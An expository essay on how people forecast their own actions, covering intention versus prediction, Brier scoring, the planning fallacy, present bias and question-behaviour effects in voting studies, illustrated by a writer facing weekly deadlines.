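# Motivated beliefs about one's own future actions: accurate self-prediction and the pursuit of goals

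## Forecasts, intentions and wishes about one's own actions

People often form beliefs about what they will do, such as finish a piece of work by the end of the week, keep to a diet or give up smoking. Such a belief is a self-forecast, an estimate of how likely one is to do a certain thing. Self-forecasts are often too favourable when the person wants a certain outcome, and psychologists and economists have tried to measure this error and find its causes. Philosophers instead consider how a belief about one's own conduct, unlike a belief about tomorrow's weather, can change what happens. This makes it less obvious what one ought to believe about one's conduct, or whether an accurate belief is the most useful one to have.

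A motivated belief is one that a person holds, or holds more strongly, because of what she wants rather than because of the evidence. It may happen to be true. Many false forecasts about one's own actions come from forgetting or misjudging things rather than from motivation.

A writer owes her editor an article every Friday. She has met three of her last ten deadlines, and she intends to meet the next one. On Monday the editor asks how the article is going, and she replies, "I'll finish by Friday." Her reply could express any of four states of mind.

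### Wishing, intending, aiming, forecasting

A writer may wish to finish an article without intending to or predicting that she will. The wish doesn't commit her to doing anything, and she can wish for things she can't have together, such as a finished article and a week at the coast.

If the writer intends to finish her article by Friday, she has a settled plan. The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that even a person's strongest desire is not an intention, because a desire need not involve any commitment to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he sees an intention as something that controls conduct, resists reconsideration and serves as a starting point for further reasoning. So the writer turns down a dinner on Thursday and works out which interviews she still needs. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, distinguish goal intentions,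 which concern an outcome, from behavioural intentions, which concern particular actions towards it. "Finish by Friday" is a goal intention and "write from nine to noon on Tuesday" is a behavioural one. She could write on every morning she had planned to and still miss Friday because the article needed more mornings.

A target is an outcome that a person organises her effort around, whether or not she expects to reach it. Bratman argues that targets differ from intentions, because it can be sensible to attempt two things in the hope of achieving one, knowing that both together are impossible. A writer with two half-finished articles and time to finish only one might work on both until Wednesday. She is aiming to finish each, but she cannot rationally intend to finish both, since that plan would contradict what she believes. Some philosophers reply that she does intend both, and that the demand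 for consistency can be relaxed in such cases. Optimism may also do less harm in a target than in a forecast. Sheeran and Webb cite work by Zhang and Fishbach (2010) in which people put more effort into optimistic goals than into realistic ones, and performed better as a result.

She might forecast a 30% chance of finishing without liking the number or giving up the plan. A forecast is good or bad depending on how well it matches what happens.

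Psychologists draw a similar distinction. In 1985 Warshaw and Davis introduced the term "behavioural expectation" for a person's estimate of the probability that she will do something, as distinct from her plan to do it. The US National Cancer Institute, in a guide to measuring such states, gives the example of a repeat drink-driver, who would give very different answers if asked whether he plans to drink and drive and whether he expects to. Researchers have not always separated the two carefully. Of 154 studies in one meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results), only 20 used pure measures of intention, while 88 mixed intention with expectation. Respondents mix them too. Davis and Warshaw (1992), in *What Do Intention Scales Measure?*, ran three experiments with 203 American students and concluded that standard intention scales often measure expectation. Much of the published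 psychology on "intentions" is therefore partly about forecasts.

The National Cancer Institute describes the evidence as mixed on whether asking people what they expect to do predicts their behaviour better than asking what they intend to do. Some meta-analyses found a slight advantage for expectations when the behaviour was difficult or socially undesirable, and others found none. The institute's explanation is that people are poor at estimating what a forecast should take into account, such as their own past behaviour and the chance that circumstances will change.

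### Two routes to a view of Friday

The writer has met three deadlines out of ten, which suggests a rate of 30%, and her editor would reach the same figure from the same record. Ten Fridays is a small sample, and a true rate of 20% or 45% could easily produce three successes. If her true rate were 90% and each Friday were independent, the chance of three or fewer successes in ten would be about 1 in 100,000.

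Or she can decide to do it. If she says "I will, because I have decided to", she also has a belief about what will happen on Friday, but she has formed it without counting up any evidence.

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) distinguished expressions of intention from predictions by the justification, if any, that the speaker would give. The same sentence can express either. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, uses the example of a student who says "I am going to fail this exam". If he explains that he has failed every other exam in the class, he was making a prediction, but if he explains that he wants to annoy his parents, he was expressing an intention. Anscombe also considered cases where a speaker might say both "I am not going to", as an intention, and "I am going to", as a belief. Our writer could sincerely say both about missing her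 deadline.

Stuart Hampshire, in *Freedom of the Individual* (1965), connected the contrast between deciding and predicting with freedom. According to *Philosophy* (1966), a notice of the book in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, he held that a relatively free person's decisions are the best guide to what that person will do, and that such a person knows himself mainly by making up his mind and only secondarily by observation and induction.

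Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, explains Hampshire's image of two routes by distinguishing two questions. Anyone can use evidence to answer whether the writer will finish, but only she can settle whether *to* finish, and she does so by considering her reasons for finishing. Answering one question does not answer the other, even when the forecast is certain. In Hieronymi's example, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you take a walk at lunchtime. You believe them completely. But to walk intentionally, you still have to decide to walk, and you will do so by thinking of the fresh air, or whatever else seems to you to favour walking, not by consulting your prediction. Similarly, the writer's estimate of her chance of finishing by Friday does not settle whether to sit down and write.

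Philosophers disagree about whether intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Paul Grice pointed out that "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds peculiar, which makes sense if intention does involve this belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an apparent counterexample from Bratman, in which a man intends to post his bills on the way to work but, knowing that he is forgetful, does not believe that he will. Defenders of the link can reply that he intends only to *try*, but he may well doubt that he will remember even to try. A more promising reply treats belief as a matter of degree and claims only that forming an intention makes a person more confident that she will act than she would otherwise be. That version fits the writer, who can intend to finish without being sure that she will. It does not settle how much more confident her decision entitles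 her to be.

### Scoring a forecast

Once the forecast is a probability, one can check it against what happens. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so when a well-calibrated person gives things a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. One cannot tell from a single Friday whether the writer is calibrated, because things with a 30% chance sometimes happen.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the writer misses her deadline, a forecast of 0.3 that she would meet it scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and a forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

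| Forecast | Score if she misses Friday | Score if she finishes | Average score if her true chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.57 |

The confident forecast wins by a wide margin in the weeks when she finishes, which may be part of why it is tempting. Over many weeks it loses. If q is her true chance of finishing and p the chance she states, her average score comes to

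(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) is the uncertainty in the Fridays themselves, 0.21 in her case, and stating a different number doesn't change it. The term (p − q)² is the amount added to her score for stating a number other than the true one. It is zero only when p = q, so someone who wants a low score has no reason to forecast higher or lower than q.

She could still do better than a flat 0.3. If she learned to tell in advance which weeks were the good ones, and forecast high in those and low in the rest, her average would fall below 0.21. Someone who says 30% every week can be perfectly calibrated and know nothing about this week in particular. (All this takes q as given whatever she believes, which is wrong if the forecast itself helps to bring the result about.)

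### How much an intention is worth as evidence

The writer may object that her record doesn't show that she has really made up her mind this time. Should that change the forecast, and if so, by how much?

The best-known experimental evidence comes from *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006), which gathered 47 experiments. In each one, researchers randomly assigned people to a comparison group or to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions, then measured what both groups did. On average the treatments raised intentions by d = 0.66, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. Behaviour changed by d = 0.36. Psychologists count the first as a medium-to-large change and the second as small-to-medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, 0.36 puts the average treated person ahead of about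 64% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect.

Changes in intention may not account for all of that 0.36. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, note that the same meta-analysis included 15 further experiments in which the treatments barely changed intentions (d = 0.07) but behaviour still changed by 0.20. However, treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more. Later meta-analyses have found both smaller and larger effects on behaviour than the 2006 figure. One, of 11 experiments on physical activity, found that a change of 0.45 in intention went with a change of only 0.15 in behaviour. Another, of 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating, found changes of 0.64 in intention and 0.41 in behaviour.

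These experiments measure how much people's behaviour changes when somebody strengthens their intentions. The writer needs to know how well her present intention predicts what she will do, which is a slightly different question. Intentions predict behaviour better than the experiments alone would suggest. Conner and Norman put the average correlation between intentions and later behaviour at 0.42 across 465 studies, and an older synthesis that Sheeran and Webb cite put it at 0.53. Squaring those figures, intentions account for between 18% and 28% of the variation in what people do. But the correlation drops to 0.22 in studies that also took account of past behaviour.

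A simpler breakdown, also Sheeran's, is more use to a forecaster. Across a range of health behaviours, the National Cancer Institute reports, the median share of people without a good intention who duly did nothing was 93%. Of those who did have a good intention, about half never acted on it. Sheeran and Webb call these people "inclined abstainers", and lay most of the gap between intention and behaviour at their door. So knowing that someone intends to act might take a forecast from roughly 7% to roughly 50%. That is a large step, and calling intention weak evidence would undersell it. It is weak support for a forecast of 90%. (Articles are not cancer screenings, and the exact figures will not carry over.)

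We know the writer's record as well as her intention. Presumably she intended to meet the other ten deadlines too. If so, her intentions to finish by Friday succeed 30% of the time, and having the same intention again is no reason to raise that estimate. Only something that sets this week's intention apart from the earlier ones could justify a higher number. The best candidate in the research is stability. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions held steady, and at 0.27 among people whose intentions wavered.

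### Thursday's preferences

Some intentions fail because people forget them. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot to carry out an intention after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. A writer is unlikely to forget her deadline, though. She has more reason to worry that on Thursday she will remember the plan but no longer want to follow it.

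Economists call one source of such reversals present bias. People give extra weight to immediate burdens and rewards, so their preferences change when the moment arrives. Economists often model this by multiplying future burdens and rewards by a fraction, say 0.7, and leaving present ones at full weight. Suppose Thursday's writing will take 6 units of effort and the finished article will be worth 8 units to her the week after. On Monday, both are in the future, so the plan is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4 and she favors it. On Thursday, the effort is in the present, so the plan is worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4 and she does something else.

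A naive agent has present bias but does not foresee it. On Monday she expects to want on Thursday what she wants now, so she forecasts that she will write. A sophisticated agent has the same bias but foresees it, so she forecasts that she will not write unless something changes. Her foresight does not make the work any more attractive on Thursday.

The naive forecast is wrong but not motivated, because a mistake about what the writer will prefer on Thursday is enough to produce it. But she also wants the article finished, and that wish could inflate her forecast too. So could the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own tasks to take less time than similar tasks have taken before. What distorts her forecast, and by how much? Would an accurate forecast help her finish, or would she work less hard once she believed it? How can she improve her forecast, or finish the article despite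 a poor one?

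## How wanting an outcome distorts the forecast

When the writer says on Monday that she will finish by Friday, she is probably making the common mistake of underestimating how long her work will take. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, all in the last term of an honours thesis, to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit it. Their predictions averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days, and fewer than a third finished within the time they had predicted. Both averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the gap for the whole group was almost certainly wider.

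The students also predicted how long they would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, and just over half of the students took even longer than they had predicted.

To test whether students made optimistic predictions only to sound efficient, the researchers asked 104 other students to name one academic and one non-academic project they meant to finish in the coming week, and to predict when they would finish each. They told half of the students that the purpose was to compare predictions with results, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, the students were 74% sure they would finish their academic project by the time they predicted, but 37% did. Someone who always says 74% and succeeds 37% of the time adds (0.74 − 0.37)², or about 0.14, to her average Brier score.

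The forecasts were still informative. Students who predicted later dates for their theses tended to finish later, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. A supervisor who added three weeks to every estimate would have removed nearly all of the bias and kept the ranking. This is compatible with Osberg and Shrauger's 1986 report that people can predict their own behaviour fairly accurately, because a person can be good at telling her easier tasks from her harder ones and still be too hopeful about all of them. Buehler writes in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that conscientious people often finish well before procrastinators, but both groups typically underestimate how long they will take.

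### Plans and past records

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the planning fallacy in 1979, thought it came from taking an inside view, which means predicting from the steps of the task at hand. An outside view instead considers how long similar tasks took, or how often similar attempts succeeded. The writer's "I'll finish by Friday" comes from the inside view and her 30% from the outside view.

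Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud into a tape recorder while they predicted when they would finish a school project. On the recordings clear enough to use, 71% of the thoughts were about how the work would go and 3% were about what might go wrong. Only 7% were about past projects, and most of those were about successes. The students were 84% sure of their predictions, but 44% finished by the time they had predicted.

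This fits the inside-view explanation but doesn't establish it. Students who mentioned the past were no less likely to be late than students who didn't, but too few mentioned it for the comparison to mean much. People may also leave out what guides their predictions. These students rarely mentioned their deadlines, even though their predictions followed them closely.

Another experiment varied what students thought about before making a prediction. The researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first described how far before the deadline they had usually finished similar assignments, and the researchers asked them to keep this in mind. A third group also described their past, then worked out the date on which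 they would finish the tutorial if they behaved as usual. They also wrote a plausible story, based on their own experience, of how they might finish it then.

| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished in the predicted time | Average size of the error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
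| Recalled them and connected them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling past assignments did almost nothing to reduce the bias in students' forecasts. Students wrote that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, then predicted that they would finish the current assignment well ahead of it. Only the students who had to connect their past experience to the current assignment gave unbiased forecasts.

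But their forecasts were no more accurate. The average error stayed at about two days, because some students were now too pessimistic and their errors cancelled out those of the students who were still too optimistic. It's also unclear which part of the exercise worked. Writing a story about finishing late might make a forecast less optimistic even if the story has nothing to do with the student's past. And students would have been much too pessimistic if they had copied their usual record, since they finished the tutorial far earlier than they remembered finishing other assignments. The writer's record is a better guide than theirs, because her ten Fridays involved the same kind of article for the same editor.

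### Explaining the record away

Someone can write down that she is usually late and then ignore it. Buehler and colleagues suggest that this happens because people explain their failures in ways that make those failures seem irrelevant. For example, an academic who got nothing done last weekend blames a visit from his in-laws. They are away this weekend, so he expects to work and takes another full briefcase home.

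There is some evidence for this. In the thinking-aloud study, students explained why they had once finished a project late, and independent raters judged these causes to be more temporary and more specific to the project than the causes students gave for a friend's lateness. In the computer experiment, students who finished later than they had predicted also rated their reasons as more temporary and specific than students who finished on time did. But the late students may have been right, since some people do have less settled lives, and illness on the day is a temporary reason for being late. Students in the thinking-aloud study also chose which failure to describe and may have picked an unusual one.

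Our writer could do the same with her seven missed Fridays. One week a source cancelled, another week she had a cold, and so on. Each explanation may be true, but she would be wrong to infer that this week will be free of interruptions when most of the earlier weeks had one.

People who neglect their past record when predicting their own actions may do so because planning directs their attention to the future, or because the record is unpleasant to think about. Only the second explanation involves motivation, but a recording of their thoughts would sound the same either way. Kunda (1990) describes a view on which both explanations could be true. People reach the conclusions they want by ordinary thinking, such as remembering and comparing, and their motives help determine which kind of thinking they use. If that's right, evidence that people neglect the past doesn't rule out motivation. To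 test for it, researchers have to vary how much people want the outcome and see whether their forecasts change.

### Making people want it more

Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald published such a test in 1997. Taxpayers who expect a refund have a reason to file early, and those in the study predicted earlier filing dates than taxpayers who expected no refund. The two groups differed more in their predictions than in when they actually filed. This is suggestive, but people who are owed a refund may differ from other taxpayers in many ways. So the researchers also ran a laboratory experiment in which they offered some participants money for finishing a task quickly. The offer also made forecasts more optimistic.

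Of all the evidence on the planning fallacy, this evidence comes closest to showing that wanting an outcome changes the forecast, but it is less clear than it sounds. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, a master's thesis by MacDonald (1995) that Buehler supervised, describes two experiments on the same question. Participants solved anagrams in two timed trials and then predicted how long a further trial would take. MacDonald offered some a prize for finishing quickly, some a prize for predicting accurately, some both and some neither.

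The results only partly matched her hypotheses. In the first experiment, the prize for accuracy increased the optimistic bias, mostly because the people who could win it took longer over the anagrams. That didn't happen again in the second experiment, where the prize for speed led people to predict shorter times and to finish faster.

This last result shows what a good test has to measure. If a prize makes the writer work faster, then she should predict an earlier finish, and doing so is no distortion. Wanting distorts her forecast only if the forecast moves further than her conduct. (The tax study passes this test.)

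MacDonald also asked participants what they had been thinking. Those offered a prize for accuracy were more likely to work out their average past time and base their prediction on it, while those offered a prize for speed were more likely to discount their past times and expect to improve. This fits Kunda's view that motive affects which evidence a person uses. MacDonald also describes an experiment by Byram in which people estimated how long a task would take without knowing whether they would have to do it. They gave even shorter estimates when they later came to the laboratory. Byram suspected that people who faced a long and tedious job had more reason to believe it would be quick.

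Prizes raise a further difficulty, because money for finishing early strengthens both a person's wish to finish early and her intention to do so. Her forecast might become more optimistic because she wants to believe something pleasant, which would make it a motivated belief, or because she notices how determined she is and takes that as evidence, which would not.

### Starting from the intention

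Koehler and Poon proposed in 2006 that people base predictions of their own actions mainly on how determined they feel. A person can easily judge how strongly she intends to do something by consulting how she feels at that moment, but judging how likely she is to do it is hard. On their account, people start from the strength of their intention and then adjust too little for everything else that affects what they do.

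A statistical rule shows roughly how much adjustment is enough. When a cue and an outcome are imperfectly correlated, the best prediction of the outcome is less extreme than the cue. If intention and behaviour correlate at 0.42, the average that Conner and Norman give, a person whose intention is one standard deviation stronger than average should expect her behaviour to be only 0.42 standard deviations above average. Kahneman and Tversky found that people's intuitive predictions tend to be as extreme as their impression of the cue, even when they readily admit that the cue is unreliable.

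On Koehler and Poon's account, strengthening an intention should raise people's forecasts more than their chance of following through, and making the intention easier to carry out should raise their chance of following through more than their forecasts. In one experiment, they asked people how likely they were to take part in a later online survey for a student's research project. Some people read that their help was crucial, and others that it would merely be useful. Those who read "crucial" had stronger intentions and gave higher forecasts, but they were hardly more likely to take part. A reminder just before the survey opened had a substantial effect on participation but little effect on the forecasts.

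The reminder result is hard to explain by motivation alone. People who wanted to believe they would help had good reason to treat a reminder as grounds for confidence, but they gave it little weight.

Researchers in Ontario later studied what people do with the obstacles they foresee. They stopped 211 shoppers who were leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or gardening project, and asked how likely they were to finish the project within 30 days. Nearly two-thirds said 100%. A month later, the researchers reached 130 of the 211. These people had given themselves a 92% chance on average, but 75% reported finishing. Among those who had said 100%, 85% reported finishing.

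In a second study, the researchers telephoned 314 local residents and asked about something they hoped to do within three months but had not yet begun. The average forecast was 67%, but only 31% of the 266 people they reached again had done it in that time. People aged 40 and over overestimated their chances by 38 percentage points, and younger people by 33.

One might think that these people forgot about obstacles, or played them down. The researchers tested both ideas:

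- In each study they asked some people to rate possible obstacles and competing demands *before* giving a forecast, and others afterwards. If people normally forget about obstacles, then the reminder should have lowered their forecasts. It made no reliable difference. The average went from 92% to 89% in the store and from 64% to 69% on the telephone, and both changes were small enough to be chance.
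- In the telephone study they asked again at the end how much obstacles and competing demands had mattered. On a ten-point scale, people had rated obstacles at 5.8 beforehand and put them at 6.0 afterwards. Competing demands went from 6.3 to 6.5. So people had not played them down.
- They built a statistical model that combined each person's forecast with her ratings of the obstacles. It was no better at telling who would finish than the forecast alone, which suggests that people had already allowed for the obstacles they could name.

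In the telephone study, people with stronger intentions gave higher forecasts, but their success did not rise as much, so those with the strongest intentions were the most overconfident. The hardware store study gave weaker evidence because nearly 80% of the shoppers chose the highest possible rating for their intention. Those shoppers gave themselves a 97% chance of finishing, and 79% did. The rest gave themselves a 73% chance, and 63% finished. The shoppers with the highest rating were therefore more overconfident, by 18 percentage points compared with 10, but the difference could be due to chance.

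The researchers then drew more attention to obstacles in a study of 266 students who could give blood at some point in the next eight months. About half went through a list of things that might stop them, such as forgetting, being too busy or being afraid of needles, and a list of things that might help. These students agreed more strongly than the others that such obstacles could prevent them from donating (5.4 against 4.7 on a nine-point scale), but their forecasts didn't fall, and they gave their intentions as much weight as the others did. Forecasts rose by about 11 percentage points for each extra point of intention on a nine-point scale. The researchers did not check who gave blood, so this experiment can't show that the students gave their intentions too much weight. Koehler and Poon's study of blood donation suggests that they did, since only 20% of the students in that study donated.

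The researchers concluded that they didn't need motivated reasoning to explain the optimism they found. That seems fair for obstacles, but the result is weaker than it may appear. They could only ask about obstacles people could name, and people weren't very good at naming the right ones. Ratings before and after correlated at 0.23 for obstacles and 0.35 for competing demands. Other psychologists have found that drawing attention to obstacles does reduce optimism. A motive could also affect how much weight people give their intentions, which these studies measured but didn't explain. Someone who wants to think well of her chances may be quick to treat her determination as evidence that she'll succeed.

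If Koehler and Poon are right, wanting to finish the article still distorts the writer's forecast, but not through wishful thinking. Her desire makes her intend firmly to finish, and she then overestimates how much a firm intention raises her chances of finishing.

### Predicting other people

People predict other people's actions differently from their own, but not necessarily more accurately. Buehler and colleagues recruited 123 more students and gave each one information about a student from the computer experiment, including that student's own prediction. These observers predicted that the work would take 8.5 days. The students themselves had predicted 5.5 days, and it took 6.8. So the students underestimated the time and the observers overestimated it, and the observers' average error was no smaller.

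Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past when they explained their thinking, compared with 2% of the students. This can't fully explain why observers were less optimistic, because some of them learned nothing about the student's record and still predicted 8.0 days. They saw only the thoughts that the student had written down while predicting, which were nearly all plans. A plan is apparently more convincing to the person who made it than to a stranger, which suggests that attention to the plan isn't enough to produce the optimism. Unlike the observers, the student also wants to be finished and feels determined.

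In a paper published in 2000, Epley and Dunning found a similar difference in predictions about generosity. They asked Cornell students about an upcoming charity flower sale. 
83% of the students predicted that they would buy at least one flower, and on average they expected 56% of their fellow students to do so. In the end, 43% did. In another experiment, students predicted that they would give $2.44 of a $5 payment to charity and that others would give $1.83. The actual average was $1.53.

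Epley and Dunning's students overestimated their own kindness but were roughly right about other people's. When they predicted a stranger's choice, they were willing to use information about how people generally behave, but they were unwilling to use it when they predicted their own. This looks more like motivation than the thesis dates do, because being generous is flattering in a way that finishing a computer tutorial isn't. But Koehler and Poon's account also covers this case, since a student who sincerely intends to buy a flower can feel her own intention but not anyone else's.

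In 2006 Epley and Dunning compared self-predictions with predictions of others in more detail. Self-predictions were more biased, but they distinguished more accurately between people who would act and people who wouldn't. The thesis study showed the same pattern. The writer is probably better than her editor at judging whether this is one of her better weeks, but worse at estimating how many good weeks she has.

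### Thursday's work, seen from Monday

The errors described so far are in people's predictions of what they will manage to do or how kind they will be. Economists have studied the narrower question of whether people are naive or sophisticated about their own present bias.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) tested this with an unpleasant job, transcribing rows of blurry letters. Participants chose how many rows to do at various rates of pay, sometimes for a later date and sometimes for right away. They also predicted what they would choose when the later date arrived. They agreed to less work when it had to be done immediately, but they barely allowed for this in their predictions. On average, they behaved as if they multiplied future costs and rewards by about 0.83, and predicted as if the figure would be close to 1, where 1 means no present bias.

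A figure of 0.83 is a milder discount than the 0.7 in the earlier example. On Monday the writer favours any work whose reward is greater than its effort. On Thursday she does it only if 0.83 times the reward is greater than the effort, so the reward must exceed the effort by about 20%. She will therefore drop plans that are only slightly worth the effort and keep to the rest.

Augenblick and Rabin's result measures how naive people are but doesn't explain why. People may never have noticed how differently they feel when the work is in front of them, or they may have noticed and prefer not to dwell on it.

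Brunnermeier et al. (2008), in *The Planning Fallacy*, develop the second possibility as an economic model. They start from the planning fallacy and people's tendency to leave most of their work until the end. In their model, some of this optimism is worth having, because a person who expects an easy week enjoys the expectation.

Suppose an article takes six hours of work over two days, and the unpleasantness of a day's work is the square of the hours. The best plan is three hours a day, for a total unpleasantness of 3² + 3² = 18. If the writer believes the article will take only five hours, she works 2.5 hours on the first day, discovers her mistake, and works 3.5 on the second, for a total of 6.25 + 12.25 = 18.5. Her mistake adds half a unit of unpleasantness, but on the first day she expected a total of only 12.5, which made that day much better if dread counts for anything. If she believes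 it will take four hours, she works two and then four, for a total of 20. Doubling the mistake quadruples the added unpleasantness, from 0.5 to 2, but lowers the total she expects by only another 4.5, compared with 5.5 the first time. So a person who cares about both the actual and the expected unpleasantness would choose to be moderately optimistic.

This is motivated belief in a strict sense, because the optimism exists for the sake of how it feels. If real people do this too, they should become more realistic when mistakes have worse consequences. MacDonald's prizes for accuracy are a rough test of that, and they didn't reliably reduce the bias. But the prizes gave people only a limited reason to be accurate, and in the first experiment they also changed how people did the task. Motivated naivety makes sense in the model, but the experiments on tedious work don't show that it is common.

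### Is the forecast really an aim?

Baumeister, Vohs and Oettingen argue, under the name "pragmatic prospection", that people think about the future mainly to influence it, starting with what they would like to happen and then considering what it would take. On this view, someone who says "I'll finish by Friday" may be naming a target, and it would be a misunderstanding to score her statement as a forecast and call it mistaken. Anscombe made the related point that if a man comes home with things that don't match his shopping list, the mistake is in his shopping and not in the list.

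This explanation is less plausible for the experiments, though it surely describes some of what people tell their editors. Students gave dates they were 74% sure of, and their dates were just as hopeful when they knew somebody would check. They also missed their worst-case dates, which nobody aims for.

The Ontario studies contain a more direct test. If people treat "How likely are you to finish?" as another way of asking "How much do you intend to?", the two answers should predict success equally well. In the hardware store, forecasts correlated with success at 0.36 and intentions at 0.22. On the telephone the figures were 0.29 and 0.22, a difference that could be chance. People also took foreseen obstacles into account when forecasting, but not when rating their intentions. So people can tell the two questions apart, and their answers about likelihood are more realistic, though still not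 realistic enough.

This does not rule out a weaker version of the idea, in which people may start from what they aim to do and adjust too little when predicting what they will do. Koehler and Poon say something similar about intention.

The three explanations do make different predictions about what would change the writer's answer:

| What changes | If her belief is motivated | If she overweights her intention | If she is stating an aim |
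|---|---|---|---|
| She will be paid for an accurate answer | It becomes more realistic, if the pay is worth more to her than the comfort | It barely changes, because she is already trying | It becomes much more realistic, because she now has a reason to forecast |
| She wants the outcome more, but her intention is no stronger | It rises | It stays the same | It rises only if she decides to aim higher |
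| She has to make arrangements that depend on the answer | She relies on it | She relies on it | She leaves herself some slack |
| She sees how often equally strong intentions have failed | She finds reasons why this week is different | It falls, once she sees how to use the information | It stays the same |

Rough versions of some of these comparisons already exist. People rely on their hopeful forecasts when spending their own money, for example when they join gyms they then seldom visit, and this counts against the idea that the forecasts are only aims. The students who recalled their past lateness and ignored it behaved as the motivated explanation would predict. But other students changed their forecasts after working out what their past implied for the current task, as people who had made an honest mistake would.

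The comparison in the second row would be the most informative, but it is the hardest to arrange, because the writer would have to want the finished article more without becoming more determined to finish it. Wanting and intending are easy to separate when the outcome is outside her control. She can want sunshine on Saturday more than she did before, but she can't intend it. When the outcome depends on her own actions, a stronger wish nearly always brings a stronger intention. An experimenter could measure her intention before and after raising the reward, and see whether her forecast rises by more than the change in intention would explain. Even then, the rise would count as distortion only if her chance of finishing had not risen just as much.

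## How making a forecast changes what one does

Making a forecast may also change the writer's chance of finishing. Once she has told her editor "I'll finish by Friday", she may start sooner, work harder to avoid looking foolish, or relax because the matter feels settled. Most of the studies described so far compare people's predictions with what they later did, as if predicting did not affect their behavior.

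Most researchers ask some people to forecast their own behavior and don't ask others, which tests whether making a forecast changes behavior at all. A few have tested whether an optimistic forecast changes it more than a pessimistic one. Someone deciding whether to believe she has a 30% or a 90% chance of following through needs the second kind of study, because she will have a forecast either way.

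### Errors that partly erase themselves

In an early demonstration published in 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked students at Indiana University to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, report that 49% of these students said they would. When actually asked to collect, 31% of the students who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of students who had not.

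If the 4% shows what students do without being asked for a prediction, the prediction of 49% was 45 percentage points too high. For the students who made it, it was only 18 points too high, because many of them then did as they had predicted. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing", though here making the prediction removed only about 60% of the error. The 31% also measures only agreement, which is easier than spending three hours asking strangers for money.

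The question-behaviour effect is a change in people's behaviour that results from asking them to predict it or to say what they intend to do.

### Asking people whether they will vote

Greenwald and colleagues tried Sherman's method on voting, because turnout could be checked against county records. On the evening before the US presidential election of November 1984, callers phoned 60 Ohio State University students who had registered to vote on campus. They asked all 60 about the place and times of voting, and asked 32 of them, chosen at random, whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes, and 26 of them voted (81%), compared with 16 of the other 28 (57%).

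That is a large effect for one question, but 60 people is a small sample. By a rough calculation from these figures, the true difference could be between 1 and 47 percentage points. In a companion experiment, the callers asked unregistered students whether they expected to register in time for the election, and 69% said yes. Registration was 7 to 12 points higher among the students who were asked, depending on how one counts those who claimed to have registered at home. With 62 students, that difference could easily be due to chance.

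Greenwald and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt their own results. The voting result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance and failed a stricter version. The callers had also taken students' full names and told them somebody might call again, so a student might have voted partly to avoid an awkward conversation.

Larger experiments followed in Seattle. Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues (1988), in *The Self-Prophecy Effect*, found no effect before the general election of 1986, when 87% of the comparison group voted anyway and left little room for improvement. They tried again before a quieter primary election in 1987. Of the people whom they asked for a prediction, 41% voted, compared with 34% of the others. With 451 people in the experiment, that difference could be chance too, but nearly all of it came from people with a middling record:

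| Elections voted in, out of the last five | Turnout without a prediction | Turnout with a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 21% | 24% |
| 3 | 33% | 59% |
| 4 or 5 | 57% | 57% |

The researchers had not expected this pattern, and a difference found afterwards in one subgroup is often due to chance, though it makes some sense that a question would sway only people who could go either way. If the pattern were real, it would be bad news for our writer, whose record of meeting three deadlines in ten is closest to the top row. About 75% of the people in that row who gave a prediction said they would vote, and 26% did.

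Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the Ohio experiment with a larger group that was more like the American electorate, and found no evidence that predicting raises turnout. According to J-PAL's summary, *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, callers telephoned registered voters in a New England town in the two days before the presidential primary of March 2000. They drew cards to decide whether to ask each person to predict whether they would vote, to give the most important reason to vote, to do both or to do neither.

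The Ohio callers had asked students to predict whether they would vote, and had also asked those who said yes to give a reason. The New England study tested these two questions separately and together, and found no significant effect on turnout in any case. Nor did it find any sign that people with a middling voting record over five earlier elections responded more. The researchers suggested that their results might differ from the earlier ones because they had studied a different kind of person, which is possible, since the Ohio voters were all students living on campus.

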